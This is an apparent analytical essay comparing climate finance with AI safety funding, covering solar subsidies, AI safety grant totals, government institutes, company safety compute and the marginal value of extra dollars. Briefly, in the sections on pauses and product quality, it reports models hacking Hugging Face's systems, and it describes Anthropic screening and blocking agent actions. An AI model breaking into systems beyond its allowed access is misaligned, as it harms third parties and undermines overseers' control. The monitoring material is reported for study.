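The cost fell about sevenfold before 2001 and almost fourfold in the later period. Almost 90% of the total drop in dollars came before 2001, but the last few dollars may matter more than the first twenty for a technology that has to compete with coal and gas.

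The 60% figure is probably too high because it counts every panel sold as a result of policy, including those that people would have bought without support. It also leaves out everything else a solar power system needs, such as mounting and installation.

### Whether subsidies led to more research

If subsidies work partly by making companies do more research, some of their effect may already appear in the corporate research figures. Gerarden models this effect directly for 15 firms that together had about 70% of the market for conventional solar panels, from 2010 to 2015. In the model, each firm decides every quarter whether to pay for an efficiency improvement that lowers its production costs from then on. The improvement is worth more to a firm that expects to sell more panels.

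Gerarden used the firms' behaviour to estimate what an improvement cost them, then reran the model without subsidies. If production costs had fallen just as fast anyway, firms would have sold 51% fewer panels. If the subsidies also caused much of the fall in costs, sales would have been 78% lower, and prices would have fallen only about a third as much as they did.

The 78% depends on a large extrapolation, which Gerarden calls somewhat speculative. Efficiency improvements explain only 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs, depending on the statistical method. He assumes that subsidies drove the other cost reductions just as strongly. Without this assumption, taking innovation into account raises the estimated benefits of the subsidies by only 4%. His model gives decent evidence that larger markets encouraged firms to improve their panels, but much less evidence about the size of the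 effect.

German customers paid for solar subsidies, but, as with research, other countries could use the resulting progress. The subsidies prompted innovation that led people to install more solar power, and 86% of that increase was outside Germany because panel makers sold the same improved products everywhere.

Hoppmann and colleagues interviewed 24 managers at nine solar manufacturers in Europe, the United States, China and Japan, and 16 other experts. They concluded that growing markets led firms to spend more on developing new technology, which supports the basic mechanism. But firms with an established product also shifted their priorities towards making more of it, since that now brought quick returns. Firms with newer designs couldn't benefit from mass production in the same way and found it harder to enter the market.

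So a subsidy can increase research spending and still narrow the range of ideas that companies explore. The paper also cites earlier work on American wind power, where firms filed fewer patents while policies were supporting deployment. *Supporting energy technology deployment while avoiding unintended technological lock-in*, a modelling study of Germany's solar tariff between 2003 and 2011, treats this danger as a matter of how governments design support.

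Patents also suggest that the kind of research changed. Huenteler et al., in *Technology Life-Cycles in the Energy Sector*, examined citations among solar and wind patents from 1963 to 2009. Solar inventors first improved the product and later worked on how to manufacture it. Wind innovation instead moved from one part of the turbine to another. The solar results may therefore be a poor guide to what subsidies do for other technologies.

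Few researchers think that subsidies can replace public research. Zachmann, Serwaah and Peruzzi (2014), in *When and how to support renewables?*, found that both kinds of support coincide with more new knowledge and more competitive products, and that they have a greater effect together. The IEA reports that after early public research on lithium-ion batteries, policies created markets that drove further improvements. If research and subsidies make each other more effective, we can't calculate exactly how much of the progress is due to each.

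### What else the subsidies paid for

Defenders of comparing research with research can accept all this and still object that a subsidy is not a research grant. A buyer mostly pays for a machine that produces electricity. In the example, people would have spent $380 million of the $487 million on the rival anyway.

Even the $107 million premium doesn't pay only for technological progress, because the new plants also replace polluting ones. If the avoided emissions are worth $60 million, a government could justify spending that much of the premium even if it expected the technology never to get cheaper. Only the remaining $47 million needs another justification, such as lower future costs.

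Economists make the same distinction for real subsidies. Gerarden reports a consensus that many solar incentives exceeded what their immediate environmental benefits could justify, though innovation may justify the rest. He estimates that subsidies brought climate benefits worth $13 billion if costs would have fallen anyway, and $24 billion if the subsidies caused much of the drop. The $11 billion difference is the part that most resembles a return on research, and it depends on his speculative extrapolation.

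Subsidies can also go to people who would have bought the product without them. Bradt estimates in *Unconventional Industrial Policy in the US Residential Solar Industry* that a Californian programme raised the number of household solar installations by only 4%. If every buyer received the same amount, about 96% of the money went to households that would have installed solar panels anyway. Counting such payments as climate spending makes the field look less neglected than it is, because they hardly add to the work done on climate change.

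California's programme supplemented other support, which probably explains part of why its effect was much smaller than the one Gerarden finds for all subsidies together. The programme also had benefits that the 4% figure doesn't include. Bradt finds that it increased the number of new installation firms by 9%, and that firms learned from each other's experience. Most of the fall in installation costs came from this shared knowledge rather than from what each firm learned on its own jobs. Research funders also want the results of their grants to spread in this way.

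Prices also fell for reasons unrelated to support for buyers. Solar manufacturers used silicon rejected by the computer chip industry until the mid-2000s, and borrowed its techniques for growing and slicing silicon crystals. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that developments outside the solar industry account for up to 23% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012. Chinese subsidies to manufacturers may have lowered prices further without making production more efficient. These subsidies are public support for the technology, but they are not part of a feed-in tariff or a research budget.

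#### Research that companies already report

Another reply is that counting the subsidy would count some research twice. Suppose a subsidy lets a solar panel maker earn an extra $50 million, and the company spends $15 million of it on research. That $15 million may already be in the company's accounts, and so in the IEA's estimate of corporate energy research, in which case adding the whole subsidy would count it again.

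The reply is partly right. About half of the progress that Kavlak and colleagues credit to market policies came through private research. A comparison therefore already captures much of that progress if it includes corporate budgets, but none if it is limited to government research budgets.

But companies don't record everything they spend on improving a product as research. Gerarden's model implies that each firm spent about $95 million a year on making its panels more efficient. Among the firms that publish accounts, median spending on research was about $20 million a year, while median investment in buildings and equipment was about $200 million. Some of the innovation spending presumably went to new machinery. The estimate is rough, with a range of $55 million to $202 million for a single improvement, but it suggests that corporate research budgets leave out much of the effort.

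### Which part of a subsidy to count

Whether to count a deployment subsidy depends on what the comparison measures. Total finance already includes the full price of the plant, so adding the subsidy would count that money twice. A comparison of money spent because of climate change should include the whole premium, which is $107 million in the example, whether or not it made the technology cheaper.

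A comparison of research budgets should include only the part of the premium that lowered future costs. This is what remains after subtracting the value of the emissions that the plants themselves avoid, payments to people who would have bought anyway, and research already included in the corporate figures. In the example, $60 million of avoided emissions, no payments to such buyers and $15 million of company research would leave $32 million.

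This is more than the zero that a research budget would count and far less than the $487 million that a total would count. Nobody can calculate it precisely for real programmes, because it requires a value for avoided emissions and a guess about what buyers would have done without the subsidy. But the premium gives an upper limit, which is enough to rule out counting every solar farm as research. The same treatment would have to apply to what AI companies spend on safety when running their systems.

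The amount that counts also depends on the year. Very little of what Germany pays in 2026 would count, since most of it goes to the owners of plants whose construction helped the industry years ago. The payments it promised between 2004 and 2012 would count for much more. Those promises still matter because neglectedness depends on everything invested so far, and they are part of the reason solar researchers now start from a panel that costs about a dollar per watt or less. A comparison of this year's research budgets leaves them out, even if it adds this year's subsidies.

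## Whether AI safety spending is nearly all research

AI safety grants pay for training courses, policy work and tests of finished AI models as well as research. AI companies also spend money on running their systems safely, which grant totals leave out. These examples weaken the assumption, made by people who compare AI safety grants with all of climate finance, that AI safety has almost nothing to deploy.

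### Grants in 2025 and 2026

The entries in Manifund's digest of funders add up to about $566 million of AI safety grants for 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied $409 million of this, or 72%, so the accuracy of the total depends mostly on that entry.

The $409 million combines $324 million from Coefficient's fund for AI with $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks, which may include grants that have little to do with AI. Leaving out the $85 million would reduce the total to $481 million. However, the public list of AI grants is incomplete. Coefficient says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is $27 million more than the list shows for its whole AI fund. A total between $480 million and $600 million seems reasonable.

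Manifund's forecasts for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion, more than three times as much. Several of the largest entries cover more than AI safety or rest on thin evidence:

- Coefficient plans to allocate $1 billion, but to catastrophic risks of every kind. Its public lists showed $287 million for 2026 by the autumn. Three large grants missing from those lists, including $160 million for an organisation called Resolution, bring this to at least $527 million.
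- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI developer OpenAI, appears at $250 million, which is Manifund's estimate. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of AI models. By November it had not published a list of recipients.
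- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, appears at $200 million because its hiring materials once gave that target. It has since taken them down.
- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, appears at $100 million, the most it plans to give to all its causes, including animal welfare.

Counting only $527 million for Coefficient and $130 million for the OpenAI Foundation would cut the 2026 total to about $1.26 billion. The final figure could well be higher, since the year had two months left. Forecasts in this field can also be far too low. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder, expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million.

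Some money appears twice because funders give to each other. For example, a fund called AISTOF made $1.75 million of grants through Manifund's platform in 2025. If Manifund's own $6 million entry includes those grants, the overlap is about 0.3% of the total. Manifund expects such overlaps to make little difference, and that looks right for 2025.

More recently, Coefficient has also invested in AI and biosecurity companies instead of only making grants. By default, it donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. According to that charity, Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. If Coefficient invests $10 million in an AI security company, the company gets the $10 million and the charity gets shares of uncertain value. Someone adding up AI safety and malaria funding could easily count the same money under both.

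### Government institutes

The British government runs the best-funded public body in the field, the AI Security Institute, which tests powerful AI models before their release. The budget plans of the government's science department, DSIT (2025), give the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article, mentions £240 million for the institute as well as an annual budget of £66 million. The £240 million appears to be the sum of the four later budgets, so adding it to them would count the same money twice. The same article puts the budget of the American equivalent at $10 million a year.

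In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. The announcement doesn't make clear how many years this covers. The money would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million if spread evenly over three years, or to £180 million if spent in one.

At that exchange rate, the institute's 2025/26 budget is about $89 million. Adding that and the American agency's figure to the grants gives roughly $665 million for 2025, not counting other governments or AI companies.

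The extra £120 million belongs to a much larger package. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary from the technology industry's trade association, lists more than £415 million for AI security:

- £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems
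- £60 million for the first phase of a national "cyber shield"

The package is worth about $557 million, almost as much as all the AI safety grants of 2025, though the government will presumably spend it over several years. Most of the money isn't for research on making AI models safe. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister says the laboratory's purpose is to protect people from emerging biological threats. The laboratory will use AI to detect and track them.

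This spending resembles adaptation to climate change. Climate Policy Initiative counts a sea wall that protects a town from rising seas, even though the wall doesn't slow warming. By the same rule, funding for a laboratory that detects engineered diseases could count as AI safety spending, because people may use AI to design them. But the laboratory would also detect natural outbreaks, and a compiler who counted only incremental cost would have to exclude the cost of that work.

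The government is also funding work even further from research. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports £40 million for a unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, go rogue.

Companies also contribute to public work in kind. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has promised British researchers computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are offering the biosecurity initiative up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. These gifts are hard to add to cash spending, because a company that gives away $10 million of computing at its usual price may spend much less to provide it, particularly if the machines would otherwise be idle.

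### What AI companies spend on safety research

Most AI developers publish no budget for safety research. An older overview of the field's funding estimated this spending at four companies by guessing the size of their safety teams and multiplying by twice a typical salary, to allow for offices, computing and other costs. The total was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Anthropic had 164 employees at the time. It now has about 5,300, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi on the company's share prospectus. The estimate is therefore too old to indicate current spending.

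The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, so the document does not settle the matter. The company did tell investors that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety.

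The company calls this figure conservative because it classed computing as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. If 4% of research computing had been mixed in this way, for example, splitting it evenly would raise the safety share to 8%. The figure could also be too high, because one week is a small sample and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety.

Press reports differ on what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni gives it as the safety share of research done by AI itself, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used 12% of all research computing. The 6% figure is the better one to use because both reports give it.

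Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). That includes running its Claude models for customers, so research's share has to be assumed. If research used half, the 6% for safety would have cost about $270 million in six months, or $540 million a year, nearly as much as all the AI safety grants of 2025. If research used only a quarter, safety computing would have cost about $270 million a year.

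Neither figure includes salaries, and for other companies not even a percentage is available. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help, including the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. It is mainly about whether AI will speed up capabilities more than safety, but the same records would let outsiders estimate safety budgets properly.

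| Source | Approximate yearly amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, 2025 | $480 million to $600 million | Some funds also cover other risks |
| Grants, 2026 | $1.26 billion to $1.85 billion | Partly forecasts |
| British AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | $89 million | Leaves out the money promised in 2026 |
| American equivalent | $10 million | Comes from one newspaper article |
| Anthropic's safety research computing, 2026 | $270 million to $800 million | Assumes that research uses between a quarter and three-quarters of all computing |

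The sum of all these rows would still be incomplete, because OpenAI, Google and other developers do safety research too. The usual grant total therefore misses a large amount of research, as well as any spending on deployment. A defender of the broad comparison can accept this and raise the AI figure, which would still consist mostly of research.

### Research, testing, training and advocacy

Some grants clearly pay for research. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic work, gave more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects. These projects fit the OECD's definition of research and development.

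Training does not count as research, because it passes on existing knowledge. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had also given $5.65 million to 95 people changing careers, an average of about $59,000 each, and $3.5 million in smaller grants for projects. Coefficient invites applications for similar work, including mentoring, events, shared offices, media and careers advice.

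Paying for training may still lead to research. If a $60,000 grant turns a software engineer into a safety researcher who stays in the field for ten years, it could easily produce more knowledge than $60,000 spent directly on experiments. But statistics on energy research don't count the cost of training future battery chemists, so counting training for AI alone would overstate AI research funding relative to energy research.

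Policy work is harder to classify as research or not. The Astralis Foundation, which expects to provide about $100 million in 2026, supports international cooperation on AI safety, particularly in Asia, and the governance of AI in Europe. Jaan Tallinn, the founding donor of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants liability laws, speed limits on AI development and off-switches. A detailed study of how an off-switch would work could count as research, but a campaign to make governments require one would not.

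#### When a test is research

Evaluations are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. Designing them counts as research, but running them routinely does not. The AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and philanthropists set up with just over $10 million, has paid for several new evaluations. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects to test whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks or help cause large-scale harm.

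The British institute probably does a good deal of both research and routine testing. DSIT says in its annual report that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The department still lists the institute's entire budget as research and development, and describes the planned funding as enough "to maintain current operations". If a third of the £66 million paid for routine testing, the research budget under the OECD's stricter rule would be £44 million.

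AI safety can therefore deploy routine tests. Governments and companies can use an existing test on each new model, much as a builder can put an existing kind of solar panel on each new roof. Official bodies seem unable to meet the demand for this work. Founders Pledge, which made five grants in this area in the first half of 2026, argues that British, American and EU regulators need outside experts just to meet their basic duties.

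#### How much of the grant money is research

Manifund's digest doesn't divide grants by use, so any estimate of the research share is rough. If everything from the OpenAI Foundation, Astralis and BlueDot went to resilience, policy and training, $361 million, or about a fifth of the expected grants for 2026, would fall outside research. That figure is too high for those three funders, because the OpenAI Foundation also supports work on the safety of AI models. But it also treats all of Coefficient's $1 billion as research, when some of that money will pay for training and events.

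The true share of AI safety spending outside research could be a third or more. If so, "nearly all research" is an exaggeration, although research could still be the largest single use. Excluding a third would reduce the 2025 grants from $566 million to about $377 million, a difference too large to ignore when comparing research budgets. A comparison of total spending would include training and policy work anyway.

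### Safeguards in everyday use

The costs of running AI systems safely are stronger evidence against the claim that AI safety has nothing to deploy. AI companies filter requests and answers to stop people from using their models for crimes or weapons. They watch for unusual behaviour, employ security staff, and pay for audits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic has "trusted access" programmes designed to block misuse of its models.

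Anthropic has given figures for one such safeguard. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. According to Soni, the company screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

We can't work out the cost of screening from the number of decisions, because some checks need only a simple rule, such as refusing access to a particular file, while others need a second AI model to read what the agent is about to do. If screening added 1% to Anthropic's computing costs, it would cost about $90 million every six months, which is about as much as the British institute's budget for a whole year. If it added 0.1%, it would cost $9 million in the same period.

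These costs are also hard to separate from research. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the 6% to 12% of computing that Anthropic devotes to safety as "safety monitoring", while Soni calls it "safety work". That could include both operating costs, such as monitoring an AI agent that is writing code, and research, such as inventing a better monitor. The percentages refer to computing for research, so they probably leave out most of the filters that protect Claude's ordinary customers.

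Audits will add to spending on AI safety. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them about as much access to its systems and data as its own risk assessment teams have. Someone has to pay the evaluators, and Anthropic's staff will have to spend time helping them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million to get AI companies to inspect each other's security. A total of grants will include the prize but probably not the hours that engineers spend on the inspections.

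### Pauses and delays as costs

Companies can also lose money by pausing or delaying training for safety reasons. In 2026 OpenAI paused some training after discovering that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Neither decision would appear in a safety budget, but each could have cost more than a large research programme.

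The cost of a training pause depends on whether the computers are put to other use. Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If a pause left a tenth of that capacity unused for two weeks, the company would waste about $69 million. If it used the computers to answer customers' requests instead, the pause might cost very little until the date the delayed model was due to go on sale.

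Delaying a finished model means losing sales. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. Suppose a one-month delay reduced that month's revenue by 5%, or $280 million. If all the company's costs fell in line with sales, it would lose only the profit on the lost sales, about $31 million at its adjusted operating margin of 11%. But most of its large cloud contracts are noncancelable, so many of its costs would stay the same. The loss would probably be closer to $280 million, unless the company found another use for the computers.

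Customers who can't buy the delayed model may buy a rival's. The company then loses $280 million, but most of that money still goes to an AI developer, and the world may be no safer if the rival's model is just as dangerous. According to thezvi, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. In an industry-wide delay, each company would lose fewer customers because no rival would have a newer model, but everyone would wait longer for the benefits.

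AI companies' lost sales don't belong in a comparison of total finance, because climate finance doesn't include the profit that a power company gives up by closing a coal plant early. Including the lost sales would require including the lost profit too. Both belong in an estimate of what society sacrifices because of each risk, like the lost consumption that Jones counts.

### Deployment or ordinary product quality?

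The argument for counting safeguards as deployment is the same as for solar panels, since research on either achieves little until somebody uses the results. A better method for detecting requests about biological weapons makes nobody safer until an AI company uses it to filter requests. The filter mainly protects people who never use the AI model. Customers find it a slight nuisance at best, because it sometimes refuses harmless questions.

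Sceptics reply that every company tries to stop its products from causing harm. A business that uses AI agents doesn't want them to delete its files, and an AI developer whose models break into other companies' computers can expect to be sued. OpenAI had good commercial reasons to pause training after the Hugging Face attack, even if it didn't care about catastrophes. Counting all such work would raise the same problem as with Alphabet, where almost any effort to make software work as intended could be counted as AI safety.

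The company's account of its motives doesn't resolve this. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay real costs for safety, and wants to sound as much as possible like a normal company. That might be because its safety work is mostly normal business, or equally because investors dislike hearing about expensive sacrifices.

Each view is right about some of the costs, so it makes more sense to sort them one by one. A useful test is whether the company would still pay for something if only its customers' interests mattered. It would make its agents reliable, but it probably wouldn't refuse a paying customer's questions about dangerous viruses unless it had legal or reputational worries. Security is a mixed case because protecting a model from thieves guards the company's most valuable property and also keeps a dangerous tool away from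 criminals.

| Cost | In total spending | In money spent because of the risk | In research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against weapons and other severe misuse | Yes | Most of it | Only the design of new filters |
| Screening what AI agents do | Yes, where it prevents severe harm | Only the extra screening | Only new methods |
| Protecting models from theft | Partly | Only the extra security | Rarely |
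| Making a product reliable for customers | No | No | No |
| Sales lost through a delay | No | Yes, if the risk caused the delay | No |

The climate totals mostly leave out operating costs, and applying that rule strictly to the first column would leave out the cost of running a filter. This would favour climate change, whose main remedies are expensive to build and cheap to run, over AI safety, whose safeguards use computing power every time someone uses the model. Including operating costs on both sides would be fairer.

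Adding safeguards can easily double the AI figure, because that figure is so small, but the total would still be far below climate finance. Even if all of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 counted as safety, it would come to $8.95 billion, less than half a percent of a year's climate finance.

Safeguards can also help research, as early solar panels did. Each of the 21,000 actions that Anthropic blocked in August was either something an AI agent should not have done or something a filter was too strict about, and engineers can use both kinds of example to build a better filter. How much this helps the rest of the field depends on whether the company shares what it learns. If it doesn't, a donor may pay outside researchers to rediscover the same problems.

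## How far the choice of basis changes the answer

Total climate finance in 2025 was about 3,600 times as large as that year's AI safety grants, but public research on low-emission energy was only about 76 times as large. The table sets these and other climate figures against three AI figures:

- $566 million of grants in 2025
- $1.85 billion of grants expected in 2026, the sum of the entries in Manifund's digest
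- $2.5 billion for 2026, which adds the British and American government institutes and a middle estimate of what Anthropic spends on computing for safety research

| Climate figure | Amount | Ratio to 2025 grants | Ratio to 2026 grants | Ratio to wider 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance, 2025 | $2,060 billion | 3,600 | 1,100 | 820 |
| Public low-emission research plus all corporate energy research | $203 billion | 360 | 110 | 81 |
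| Public low-emission energy research | $43 billion | 76 | 23 | 17 |
| The same without nuclear | $32 billion | 57 | 17 | 13 |
| Gifts to reduce emissions, 2024 | $11.7 billion to $18.4 billion | 21 to 33 | 6 to 10 | Not comparable |

The choice of basis changes the ratio of climate spending to AI risk spending more than the choice of AI figure does. Moving from total finance to public research divides the ratio by 48, while replacing the 2025 grants with those expected for 2026 divides it by 3.3. Using the more cautious 2026 forecast of $1.26 billion would raise every ratio based on that year's grants by nearly half. The table has no row for incremental cost because no reliable world total exists.

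Counting AI companies' research alongside corporate energy research lowers the 2026 ratio from 110 to 81. That is probably still too high, because the wider AI figure includes only one developer, Anthropic. If other developers together spent as much as the estimate for Anthropic, the ratio would be about 67.

The years don't match exactly either. Corporate energy research and climate gifts are 2024 figures, and the 2026 ratios use older climate figures throughout. This hardly matters for total finance, which is growing by only about 2.5% a year, but it matters more for gifts. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, report that foundations' climate giving grew by 30% in 2024. If giving by both foundations and individuals grew at that rate for two more years, the 2026 ratio for gifts would rise from between 6 and 10 to between 11 and 17. So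 far there are only early signs that giving held firm or rose in 2025.

A different climate total would change little. *Global landscape of energy transition finance 2025*, a joint report by the International Renewable Energy Agency and Climate Policy Initiative, puts energy transition investment at $2.4 trillion in 2024. Using this figure would raise the highest ratio from 3,600 to about 4,200.

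Counting all past spending, as in the logarithmic model, widens the gap. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for AI safety in 2017. If spending grew at a constant rate from there to $566 million in 2025, it totaled about $1.4 billion from 2019 to 2025. Climate finance over the same years was about $10.9 trillion, roughly 8,000 times as much.

### What the ratios imply for an extra dollar

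In the logarithmic model, an extra dollar is worth *k*/*R*. Dividing climate's *k* by AI safety's gives how many times more good an extra dollar would do in climate if both fields had the same budget. Given the grants expected for 2026, an extra dollar does more good in climate only if this ratio is above 1,100 using total finance, or above 23 using public research spending.

Suppose someone puts this number at 50. Comparing total finance then implies that an extra dollar does 22 times as much good in AI safety as in climate, while comparing public research budgets implies that it does about twice as much good in climate. If the number is below 23 or above 1,100, both bases give the same answer about where an extra dollar does more good.

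Many people who worry mainly about human extinction would put the ratio of climate's *k* to AI's far below 23. Segall and Margetts, in *Climate stabilization*, cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk, which are about 1 in 1,000 for climate change by 2100 and 1 in 10 for AI. If the two risks were equally easy to reduce, climate's *k* would be a hundredth of AI's, and the comparison would favor AI safety by a factor of more than 2,000 even on the research basis. The choice of basis therefore matters mostly to people who also give a lot of weight to other harms, such as deaths from heat and hunger.

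The person who chose 50 also wrongly used the same *k* for all climate work and for climate research alone. Public low-emission research receives about 2% as much money as total climate finance. If it also accounted for 2% of climate's *k*, an extra dollar of research would be worth as much as an extra dollar of climate finance, and the two bases would give the same answer. The research basis favours climate only if research's share of *k* is larger than its share of the money.

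An extra dollar of climate research is probably worth more than an average climate dollar. The IEA estimates that about a quarter of the emission cuts by 2050 in its net-zero scenario depend on technologies still under development. If research accounted for a quarter of climate's *k*, an extra research dollar would be worth 12 times as much as an average climate dollar. It would then be worth more than an extra dollar of AI safety if *k* for all climate work were more than 93 times AI's. If *k* were only 50 times AI's, the AI safety dollar would be worth nearly twice as much, the reverse of the earlier result.

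A quarter is only a rough guide. Research alone doesn't produce those cuts, because the equipment still has to be built, but research also lowers the cost of technologies already on sale. The IEA's estimate was around 35% two years earlier. It fell mainly because batteries and synthetic fuels improved, and partly because the newer scenario relies less on hydrogen and carbon capture.

### If returns fall faster or more slowly

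The logarithm is one of a family of curves on which an extra dollar is worth *k*/*R*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *R* is the field's resources. Quadrupling those resources cuts the value of the next dollar to a quarter if *a* = 1 (the logarithm), to half if *a* = 0.5, and to an eighth if *a* = 1.5. The table shows how much more good a dollar would have to do in climate, at equal budgets, for climate to be the better choice when compared with the grants expected in 2026.

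| Climate figure | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All climate finance | 33 | 1,100 | 37,000 |
| Public low-emission plus corporate research | 10 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Public low-emission research | 5 | 23 | 110 |
| Gifts to reduce emissions | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 10 | 16 to 31 |

The shape of the curve can matter as much as the basis. Someone who still uses 50 for both bases would favour climate on both total finance and public research if *a* is 0.5, and AI safety on both if *a* is 1.5. The bases disagree only when *a* is between about 0.56 and 1.24. Moving from total finance to public research changes the threshold by a factor of about 7 on the gentlest of these curves and about 330 on the steepest.

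The evidence that young fields follow a square-root pattern supports a value of *a* near 0.5 for AI safety. A value of 1.5 would suit a field with a few excellent opportunities and little else worth funding, where total benefits approach a ceiling as spending grows. Nobody has measured *a* for either field. The table also uses the same curve for both fields, though a mature field and a young one may well follow different curves.

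### When a small field can't use more money

On all three curves, the first dollars achieve the most, but real fields can start much more slowly. *A cause can be too neglected* points out that the first people to work on a problem have no earlier knowledge to build on. They usually have to start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, without mentors, and persuade donors to care about a problem the donors have never heard of. A well-known charity with proven methods faces none of these difficulties.

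AI safety has passed that stage, but funding may now be growing faster than the number of people who can use it. Grants are expected to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If the workforce grew by 30%, an illustrative rate, funding per person would be two and a half times as high. Some of the extra money could buy computing power, which safety researchers need a lot of, but the rest might mostly raise salaries.

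The workforce's growth rate is uncertain. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts people at each organisation, partly by guessing what share of staff works on safety. One reader thought growth was levelling off in 2025, but the author replied that the year wasn't over and the data didn't yet include every new organisation. Another reader thought the analysis greatly undercounted the field.

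Funders also have limited staff. According to Manifund, Macroscopic has about eight staff and plans to give up to $100 million this year, or more than $12 million per staff member. It finds most of its grants through its own research and doesn't reply to most proposals. A good project can therefore go unfunded in a field with plenty of money because none of the few grantmakers has looked at it.

Low climate spending in some regions partly reflects the difficulty of spending more there, as it may in AI safety. Over 70% of the climate money that foundations directed to a single country or region in 2024 went to the United States or Europe. Menon says that foundations giving to Africa, Asia and Latin America know too few suitable organisations, lack staff who can vet them, and worry about whether the organisations can absorb the money.

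### Neglected solutions to well-funded problems

Some work can receive very little even when the total is large. Nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings, according to Abraham and colleagues. In 2024, industry received $29 billion of climate finance and waste received $10 billion.

The differences are even greater among gifts. Clean electricity got $840 million from climate foundations in 2024, more than any other sector, and AI safety grants are expected to be more than twice that in 2026. Foundations gave nearly $80 million for food and agriculture in Africa, up from $30 million the year before.

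In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linsefors and Amber Dawn (2023) argue that donors should ask how much money goes to a particular solution, not to the whole problem. Their example is nuclear war. Hundreds of millions of dollars a year go towards preventing it and the nuclear winter that could follow, but very little goes to finding foods that people could produce without sunlight, which might save a great many lives if prevention failed.

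Their climate example shows how easily people can misjudge which solutions are neglected. They name rainforest protection as a highly effective approach that only a few organisations work on. A commenter, jackva, replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions.

Dividing a field into small enough pieces also makes every piece look neglected. Climate finance could be split into 1,000 equal parts of about $2 billion, each only slightly larger than the AI safety grants expected for 2026. But if each part also has a thousandth of climate's *k*, an extra dollar is worth no more than before. A neglected solution is a better buy only if its share of *k* is larger than its share of the money, and the same is true of research.

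#### Objections from Shulman and DirectedEvolution

Carl Shulman, replying to the essay, doubts that choosing a better solution within a field can matter as much as choosing the right field. By his account, GiveWell thinks that cash given to very poor people does about 100 times as much good as the same money spent by people in rich countries, while bed nets against malaria do more than 1,000 times as much. Deciding to help the global poor therefore multiplies the good done by about 100, and picking bed nets multiplies it by only about another ten. If the best climate solution were also ten times as good as the average, climate's threshold would fall from 1,100 to 110, which is still too high for someone who puts the ratio of *k* at 50.

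Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, suspects that a neglected solution to a popular problem often has few supporters for good reasons, since many people have had a chance to take it up. He gives the example of a biotechnology start-up that makes biosensors from an unusual kind of molecule. It has almost no competitors if one counts only firms using that molecule, but many if one counts every firm that sells tests for the same purpose. Climate solutions compete in a similar way, because the more emissions fall, the less warming is left for other methods to prevent.

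#### The case of climate stabilisation

Segall and Margetts apply the argument to what they call climate stabilisation, which covers ways to slow the melting of large glaciers and to reflect a little sunlight back into space. They manage an advocacy group in this area and declare the conflict of interest. They estimate that climate stabilisation receives $15 million to $50 million a year worldwide, with less than $15 million going to governance and advocacy. AI safety grants in 2025 were at least 11 times as large. Anyone who thinks that a small budget is a strong reason to fund AI safety should take stabilisation seriously as well.

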